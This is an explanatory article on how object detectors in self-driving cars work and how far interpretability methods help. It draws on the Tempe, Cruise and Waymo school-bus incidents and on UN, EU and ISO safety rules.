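# Interpretability of object detection in autonomous driving, and why most explanation methods cover only image classification

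## What does an object detector in a car compute?

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in a camera image or laser scan and marking its location. An automated car depends on it to locate pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles and anything else the car must not hit. An object detector is a neural network that outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detection is one box with its class and score. The network learns to make detections by adjusting numerical weights during training on labelled examples, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from those weights about why a box appeared or failed to appear. Interpretability research tries to find those reasons. Most of its methods come from work on image classifiers, which give one set of class scores for a whole picture, and they are poorly suited to the longer chain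 of steps inside a detector.

### From one image to a list of boxes

In an example street scene, a woman steps off the kerb between two parked cars, and a cyclist is farther down the road. The car's camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes RetinaNet, a detector simple enough to work through for this scene with numbers.

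The image first enters the backbone, here a convolutional network. Its layers apply small filters that slide over the image and respond to local patterns, from simple ones such as edges in the early layers to larger structures in the later ones. RetinaNet reuses a backbone from image classification, including its weights. The output is a set of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one patch of the image and its surroundings. A single grid would work poorly for both the distant cyclist and a parked car that fills a third of the frame, so RetinaNet builds a pyramid of five grids. The finest has one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels and the coarsest has one for every 128 × 128. Every cell holds 256 numbers.

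The detection head comes next. Each grid cell has nine anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed size and shape (three proportions, each in three sizes). For each anchor, one small network computes a score per class, and another computes four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor towards a nearby object. For an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the finest grid alone has 125 × 75 cells and therefore 84,375 anchors. Lin and colleagues put the usual total at about 100,000 candidate boxes per image.

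Nearly all of these candidates cover background such as road, sky and walls. In training, these many easy examples used to outweigh the few real objects. The main contribution of the RetinaNet paper was a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that gives little weight to easy examples. If the network already assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer for a candidate, that candidate's loss is a hundredth of what it would be under the standard loss function.

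At run time RetinaNet discards candidates that score below 0.05, keeps at most the 1,000 best from each pyramid level, and combines the candidates from all levels. The woman at the kerb will still have a cluster of boxes around her, because many neighbouring anchors overlap her. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this on the remaining boxes.

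The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two boxes around the woman are each 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. This is above RetinaNet's limit of 0.5, so RetinaNet discards the box with the lower score.

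Now suppose the second box belongs to another adult, standing almost directly behind her. The IoU is still 0.6, so the procedure deletes a correct detection. A person can thus be missing from the final list because no candidate scored well, or because a fixed rule removed one that did. Someone who wants to explain the miss has to know which happened.

RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, which means it classifies all its candidates in a single pass. Two-stage detectors first discard most of their candidates. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design in which a small network scans roughly 2,400 positions with nine anchors each and gives every anchor an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether it contains an object of any class. A second network then classifies the roughly 300 remaining proposals and refines their boxes. Both networks share one backbone.

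In *Explaining What Machines See*, a survey of explanation methods for detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) describe two-stage models as typically more accurate but slower than one-stage models. This is a loose rule. The one-stage model RetinaNet reached an average precision of 39.1 on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, while the best two-stage model in the same comparison reached 36.8. Average precision rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. The distinction matters here mainly because some explanation methods work on only one of the two designs, as Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad note.

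A third design uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which passes the backbone's feature map to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in which every position can draw on information from every other. DETR has a fixed number of output slots, well above the number of objects in a typical image. Each slot produces either one box with a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and position. A duplicate box is left unpaired and counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. DETR was about as accurate as Faster R-CNN overall, but better on large objects and worse on small ones. The weakness on small objects matters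 for driving because a pedestrian far down the road appears small in the image.

### Boxes in three dimensions

Detectors for driving often output 3D boxes, because a car needs the distance to a pedestrian in metres and a rectangle in an image doesn't include it. A 3D box is an oriented cuboid described by seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its width, length and height, and one for its heading.

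The most direct way to obtain such boxes is with lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a set of 3D points, called a point cloud. The points have no natural order and leave most of the space empty, so a network that requires a dense grid of pixels cannot process them directly. Many detectors first sort the points into small cubes, called voxels. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) instead uses vertical columns, each 16 centimetres square. Its grid for car detection extends 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side, which makes 220,000 columns, but a typical scan puts points into only 6,000 to 9,000 of them. A small network condenses the points in each occupied column into 64 numbers, which are then placed at the column's position in the ground grid.

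The result resembles an image from above, and the rest of the pipeline is again a convolutional backbone, a head with anchors, and non-maximum suppression. Unlike RetinaNet, this network started from random weights rather than those of a photograph classifier. It processed 62 scans per second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet, an earlier detector that ran slow 3D convolutions over voxels. Other designs use the raw points, or both points and voxels.

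*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) reports that a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many voxels as one 50 metres away, so each voxel of the distant car contributes more to its detection.

In 3D, IoU is calculated from volumes instead of areas, and the same position error lowers it more for small objects. PointPillars (Lang et al.) uses a car anchor 3.9 metres long and a pedestrian anchor 0.8 metres long. If a copy of each moves forward by 30 centimetres, its IoU with the original is 3.6 / 4.2, or 0.86, for the car and 0.5 / 1.1, or 0.45, for the pedestrian. The car is still a good match, but the pedestrian fails a threshold of 0.5. IoU also doesn't distinguish front from back, since a box turned through 180 degrees has an IoU of exactly 1 with the original. PointPillars has a separate output to tell the two directions apart, which matters because an oncoming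 car and a departing one call for very different driving.

A 3D detector can also use camera images, though the network then has to infer depth. *BEVFormer* (2022) describes one influential method. A backbone extracts features from the image of each camera around the car. Attention, the transformer's mechanism for weighting information from different places, then gathers these features into a bird's-eye-view grid laid over the ground. Each grid cell also uses information from the grid at the previous time step. A detected box may therefore depend on several current images and on earlier ones, so an explanation of which pixels mattered has to cover more than one image.

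### Between the sensors and the steering

In the classical design of an automated car, the detector passes boxes to a tracker, which joins the detections of each object from frame to frame and works out its speed. A prediction module then estimates where each road user will go next, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, call this design "somewhat interpretable" because each module has a known job. They also note that errors pass from module to module, and that people chose the intermediate quantities by hand, without proof that these are the best ones for driving. A box around the woman at the kerb, for example, records where she is and how tall she is, but not that she is looking at her phone.

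Partly for these reasons, the industry has moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single training process covers everything from sensor data to driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this approach is replacing the modular chain as the dominant strategy. An end-to-end system may still contain a detector. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025), pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network and does not specify its architecture. According to *MOJITO* (2026), which proposes a fully unified model, the usual designs since the influential UniAD still extract perception features first and then pass them to a planner.

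Waymo's system is the best documented commercial case. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that merges camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. A "world decoder" uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate validation layer checks. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, showed a diagram in which the same objects and embeddings go to the decoder. According to Waymo, the stand-alone pedestrian detector belongs to the past. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the old specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" and argues for fewer, larger models. These cars still produce detections that engineers can check against the real scene, but the detections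 are now only part of what the planning component receives.

Tesla and the British company Wayve describe single end-to-end networks, though Understanding AI suspects that both understate how modular their systems are for marketing purposes. A single network can still output boxes. EMMA, a Waymo research prototype, produced both object detections and planned trajectories. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system for ordinary driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, alongside a "classical safety stack" that serves as a guardrail. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* reports a similar pairing in software meant for robotaxis.

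Companies have an interest in how they describe these systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warned of the risks of single end-to-end systems, referring to those of competitors. Still, the published designs also suggest that explicit objects remain useful for checking a car's behaviour, even where the detector has become part of a larger network.

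### The vocabulary of explanation

Zablocki and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a description, understandable to a person, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. An explanation of the box around the woman at the kerb might describe which parts of the image produced it, or whether the detector would still produce it if the parked cars were not there.

Most explanations of detectors are attributions, which assign each part of the input (a pixel, a region, a lidar point) a share of the responsibility for an output. An attribution drawn as a heat map over the image or point cloud is called a saliency map. An explanation is post hoc if a separate procedure computes it for a finished model. An inherently interpretable model is structured so that people can read its own computation as the explanation.

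Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A saliency map that highlights the woman's head and legs looks right, but the network may have relied on the gap between the parked cars. In that case, a faithful map would highlight the gap and look less convincing. Zablocki and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, and that their makers may even have tuned them to persuade.

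Papers often use three metrics to evaluate saliency maps. The pointing game counts how often the point with the highest value in the map falls inside the object's labelled outline or box. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those that have the highest values in the map, and measures how fast the model's score for the object falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the pixels in the same order, and measures how fast the score rises.

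## Why would anyone need to explain a car's detections?

The usual argument for explaining detections is that a programmer can trace an ordinary software bug to a line of code, but cannot trace a missed pedestrian to a faulty weight. Engineers who don't know why a detector missed someone cannot tell whether the miss was a fluke or one of many similar misses, or whether a fix has removed the cause. Three real failures with detailed public records make it easier to judge how far this argument holds in practice.

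### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at a place with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's recorded data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

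| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
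| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It based each prediction on an object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane, while an object labelled "other" got no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The woman walked steadily across the road, but her label kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object and did not predict that she would be in front of the car until the last moments.

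The software classed the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian, and stopping at its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 26 metres. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of one, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

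*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's final report, gives the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Nobody needed to look inside a neural network to reach these findings, or to see what was wrong with the path prediction. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software, which also contained other changes. Uber told the NTSB that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

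The logs don't show why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB says it was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. But the same document describes the crosswalk rule as part of path prediction, which happens after the software has chosen a label. Perhaps the bicycle hid her outline from the lidar, or the training data contained few people pushing bicycles. An attribution for the label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds might have helped Uber distinguish between such possibilities and decide what data to collect. This would have been useful, but less urgent than fixing path prediction, which broke down whenever a label changed.

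### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) later released a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a filing to a California regulator. Much of the analysis is blacked out. It accompanied a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

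The taxi's software had detected the woman, classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan struck her. After that, its classification of her was intermittent. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, and it began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the taxi braked because something was in the road ahead, but it was not tracking a pedestrian there.

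Exponent traced the dragging to what happened after the impact. The collision software wrongly concluded that the taxi had suffered a side collision, which triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map kept the software from recognising this. The flickering classification did not affect the response, because the software treated everything that was not a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian. A heat map for the "pedestrian" score would therefore not have helped explain the dragging.

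The woman's position did matter. Exponent found that an inaccurate object track contributed to the software misclassifying the crash as a side collision. A side camera also showed her lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them, and explaining why is a proper task for interpretability research. But part of the answer may lie outside the network. Koopman reports that the car's body hid much of the woman from the lidar just before impact, and an attribution can only divide responsibility among measurements the sensors made.

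Koopman mainly criticizes the system as a whole, because the car had tracked a pedestrian up to a collision a few feet away and then behaved as if it were "forgetting" her. He also stresses Exponent's calculation that a brake command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. Exponent gave more weight to its estimate that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. They disagree about what to expect of an automated car, and explaining its detections would not settle that.

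### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the problem as "traffic safety violations", which doesn't identify the cause. In Waymo's account, the error came after perception. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on to get out of the way because their software inferred that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. The behaviour appeared after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

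In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The question suggests that the software had not reliably identified the bus or its signals, but the wrong answer came from a person. The NTSB's account was preliminary and gave no probable cause.

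In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the review is meant to determine their causes. The regulator keeps the total number confidential, and Waymo reports no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA has not treated the incidents as a perception failure, although a car has to detect a bus's flashing lights and stop arm before it can respond to them. Investigators would first need to establish whether the cars failed to detect these signals or detected them and drove on anyway, which a log of intermediate outputs might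 show. An explanation of the detector would become important only if the cars had failed to detect the signals.

Investigators could explain the Tempe and San Francisco collisions mostly from recorded labels, tracks and planned manoeuvres, because the software passed quantities with a known meaning from one module to the next. Newer systems also pass embeddings to the planner, and nobody can read those directly from a log. If such a car brakes too late because of something in the embeddings, investigators will have less evidence they can interpret than the NTSB had in 2018. Methods for examining the inside of the network may therefore matter more for these cars than the older cases suggest.

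### Who would use an explanation?

Developers have the most obvious use for explanations. They want to find shortcuts, which are cues that often appear with an object in the training data but aren't part of it. A detector might learn that people appear near crosswalks, score well on a test set full of crosswalks, and miss someone who steps out between parked cars. Attributions for a few hundred detections could reveal this. Developers also look for gaps in the data, such as too few people pushing bicycles. They can tolerate explanations that are sometimes wrong because they can check them by editing images or retraining on new ones.

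A safety assessor has to decide whether a car is fit for the road, including in situations that nobody has tested. Evidence that the detector responds to a pedestrian's shape rather than the crosswalk underneath would help justify trusting it beyond the test set. The assessor needs an explanation that is faithful and holds for many detections. Some standards and regulations call for related evidence, as the next section describes.

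Crash investigators study a single event, so they need to know why the detector mislabeled, misplaced or missed one object at a particular tenth of a second. They depend on companies to hand over the recorded sensor data and the exact software version, and better explanation methods cannot make up for what a company leaves out. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* recounts that Cruise submitted a crash report that left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It argues that the whole industry should learn from each crash, as aviation does.

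Passengers mostly want to know why the car has just braked. "Cyclist ahead" is enough, and most of them would learn nothing from a heat map over the camera image. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, had the job of stepping in when the software failed. She got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to use any explanation.

### What test mileage can show

If a car company could simply drive until its safety was beyond doubt, assessors would have little need to know how its detectors work. The difficulty is that deaths are rare. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one for every 100 million miles. Suppose an automated fleet is exactly that dangerous and deaths occur independently. The chance that it covers *m* miles without any death is then

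$$P(0) = e^{-m/100{,}000{,}000}$$

This comes to 37% after 100 million miles, 14% after 200 million and 5% after 300 million. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need almost 14 years to drive that far. A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) makes the same argument with a slightly higher death rate and arrives at 275 million miles without a death.

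Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If they are 20% safer, they will cause about 80 deaths over 10 billion miles, where human drivers would have caused 100. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, so even after that many miles the difference is only about two standard deviations.

Waymo has passed 200 million autonomous miles, so the first of these targets is within reach of a large fleet. But the calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, and companies keep changing the software. According to Waymo, for example, the school bus behaviour began with one release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The first known incident followed on 22 September, and the millions of miles driven before the release had given no warning of the problem. An average over all miles is also a poor measure of how the cars handle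 rare scenes, such as a person lying on the road after another collision.

### Can a car be safe without explanations?

Weak evidence from mileage doesn't by itself justify interpretability, because engineers can test rare events directly. On a track or in simulation, they can repeat a scene with someone pushing a bicycle a thousand times without examining which parts of the image the network relies on. Mileage is also much better evidence about common outcomes. Injury crashes happen far more often than deaths, so a fleet gathers meaningful data on them sooner. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth that of human drivers. The figure comes from the company's own statement announcing the recall, but a difference that large would be hard to dismiss, and it would persuade most people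 more than heat maps would.

Redundancy can protect people even when nobody knows why a label was wrong. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety, and Uber later let the two systems run together. In San Francisco, the check for occupied road space made the taxi brake even though the pedestrian classification was failing. But dirt, darkness or an obstructed view can make several sensors fail at once.

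Explanations can also do harm. A heat map for the Tempe car at 2.6 seconds that highlighted the woman and her bicycle would look reassuring because the software was responding to the right place, even though the label was "bicycle" and the predicted path was wrong. An assessor who saw many such maps could gain confidence in a system that deserved less.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a similar complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). In one of her examples, a photograph of a husky produces almost the same saliency map for "husky" as for "flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, since it would then be the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot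 tell which. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends inherently interpretable models, and she denies that these must be less accurate.

Critics have disputed both parts of this argument. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed that they work. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as safety or fairness, which they can often achieve more directly. The comparison with drugs only partly fits driving, because a drug stays the same after its trial, while a car's software may change within weeks.

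Rudin's claim about accuracy is also better supported for tables than for images. Her strongest cases involve tables with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, where a few short rules can predict as well as a complicated model. A single pixel or lidar point has no such meaning. For images she relies on networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, and her evidence came from classification tasks such as naming bird species. Her argument against post hoc explanations applies to detectors without changes, but her proposed alternative still had to be shown to work for them.

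How much her objection matters depends on who is using the explanation. A developer can start from a doubtful heat map because the experiment that follows may show it to be wrong. An assessor who accepts the same map as evidence of safety may let a dangerous car onto the road.

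## What do safety standards and vehicle regulations require?

No UN or EU rule for automated cars appears to require a detector whose reasoning people can follow. The rules require manufacturers to show that a car finds the objects that matter and responds to them safely. They leave the choice of technology, and much of the choice of evidence, to the manufacturer. An explanation of a detection can be part of that evidence, but so can a track test or a simulation. The main documents also differ in legal force:

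| Document | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems | Not yet in force; would bind the countries that apply it |
| UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 | Adopted as a template for national law; not binding by itself |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for certain driverless vehicles |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but reaches cars mainly through vehicle approval law |
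| Chinese standard GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027 |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary |

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), because governments belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is open to a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China, and each country decides separately whether to write it into national law.

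Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

The United States is unlikely to copy the GTR. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, while the GTR is deliberately flexible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, China's representative told the UN working party that China had based its own standard on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

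The system must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving, which is the requirement closest to object detection. The January 2026 draft that Sidley analysed sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no technology. A manufacturer may therefore use a detector that nobody can interpret, provided it can show that the car is safe enough. The safety standard is a competent and careful human driver. Koopman and Exponent disagreed over this kind of comparison after the San Francisco crash.

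Manufacturers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, which internal and outside auditors check. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

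Monitoring after release gives manufacturers the strongest practical reason to explain detections. They must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the results to update their list of hazards. If a car misses a pedestrian and the investigation finds only that the network gave her a low score, engineers have little basis for updating that list. But the duty is only to investigate, which a manufacturer could also do by repeating the scene with changes until the car detects the pedestrian.

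Much of the monitoring will concern outward behaviour. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible warning indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This indicator can show that a car is getting too close to others, but not whether the detector is the cause.

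### What the recorder keeps

The UN rules also require a data recorder, abbreviated DSSAD. It stores time-stamped events, such as the system switching on, and more frequent measurements around a trigger such as a collision. These measurements include vehicle dynamics and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an April 2026 correction to the draft GTR made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the whole sequence of labels in Tempe, which began 5.6 seconds before impact.

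It is less clear how much of the detector's own output the recorder must keep. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the provisions on "detected objects" in February 2026, but the public summaries don't specify whether the recorder must store a class and score with each box. When a detector misses an object, investigators need the images to check whether the object was visible and the stored detections to check what the software identified.

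The recorder is meant to reconstruct events. TRL, a British transport research company, says it helps answer "what happened?", including whether the system or a person was driving and who is therefore liable. To find out why a detector missed someone, investigators would also need the exact software version and the network's full input. Compressed images may differ from what the network received.

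TRL's examples of triggers are collisions, severe system failures and unexpected handovers to a person. If the detector missed a pedestrian but the car happened not to hit them, none of these triggers would occur. The recorder will therefore preserve few of the near misses that engineers could learn from without anyone being hurt.

### Artificial intelligence as unfinished business

The draft GTR contained a statement on the use of AI, which associations of carmakers and suppliers sought to clarify in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Governments have left more specific provisions on AI for later. The UN forum may adopt a guidance document for the two texts in March 2027, but it will not help much, because it introduces no new obligations and the topics GlobalAutoRegs lists for it do not include AI.

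Japan raised the problem of opaque networks in an October 2026 presentation on end-to-end systems. Japan said that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find root causes after accidents. It proposed that governments first agree on the issues, then discuss possible requirements for these systems, and only then amend the rules.

The group responsible for this second phase holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver drafts. Under its terms of reference, proposals should be performance-based and technology-neutral, so a rule aimed only at end-to-end networks would be awkward. A duty to establish the cause of a serious failure would fit better because it could apply to any design. It would probably also do more for interpretability research than a general call for transparency.

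In the same month, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an AI management system under which authorities would check how a company handles training data, model changes and monitoring, without special product tests for AI. A company could comply without explaining individual detections.

A separate UN group on AI lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks in its *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, on GlobalAutoRegs. The draft offers illustrative practices but imposes no duties. According to a related UN summary on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road, and retraining produces a new version that must be validated again. Heat maps that an assessor accepted for the old version are weak evidence about the new one, because retraining can change which cues the network uses even if its accuracy stays the same.

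### European law

The EU already has binding rules for some driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* originally covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The European Commission has since amended it, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system.

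The 2022 text defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault, and its first example is "false/missed detection". A manufacturer is therefore responsible when the network misses a pedestrian, even if no component failed.

To get approval, the manufacturer must file documents on the sensors, software architecture, object detection performance and choice of test scenarios, among other things. The entry closest to an explanation is the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", where ADS stands for automated driving system. This would naturally refer to the design method for hand-written software, and could refer to the training data, loss function and tests for a trained network. The phrase does not suggest that the manufacturer must explain individual outputs.

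The regulation also defines an identification number for software relevant to approval, which could help crash investigators find the right version of the network.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. The Act as adopted applies its high-risk duties only indirectly to vehicles under EU approval law. It amended the approval laws so that the Commission must take these duties into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. One of the amended laws is Regulation 2019/2144, under which the Commission had issued the 2022 rules for driverless vehicles.

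A later revision of those rules could therefore include a transparency requirement for detectors. But the Commission only has to "take into account" the original duty, so it could decide that documents and test results are enough. Even the original duty would not clearly require attributions. It concerns what a deployer, such as a robotaxi operator, needs to use the system properly, and a list of boxes with reliable confidence scores might be enough for that.

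### The voluntary standards

Technical standards cover neural networks in more depth than the regulations do, but manufacturers don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, for example because a detector never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. UL 4600, an American standard, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain, but doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark.

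None of the three fully addressed machine learning. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) wrote that no standard yet explicitly addressed data-driven AI in automated driving. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in series-production vehicles. The 172-page document costs 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview contains little more than the table of contents and the introduction.

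In the introduction, ISO acknowledges that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on what makes an AI system safe enough. The document therefore focuses on the principles of an assurance argument, and each project team has to write its own. The chapter on these arguments covers the categories of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. A later chapter covers re-evaluating the argument once the cars are on the road.

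Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out between parked cars. By the same arithmetic that gives 300 million miles for road deaths, 3,000 independent test scenes without a miss support this claim with 95% confidence, provided that the scenes resemble the streets where the car will drive. An explanation could help check this assumption by revealing a problem such as the crosswalk shortcut, which would undermine the result if every test scene had a crosswalk.

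The August 2024 draft from ISO includes an example argument with "assurance claim points", which are places to justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. If the argument assumes that the detector responds to people whether or not there is a crosswalk, attributions showing this would belong at the point for that assumption. Attributions can refute the assumption more easily than confirm it, because a few detections that depend on the crosswalk would be enough to invalidate the argument, while several hundred heat maps that look right would still not establish what the detector does in the next scene.

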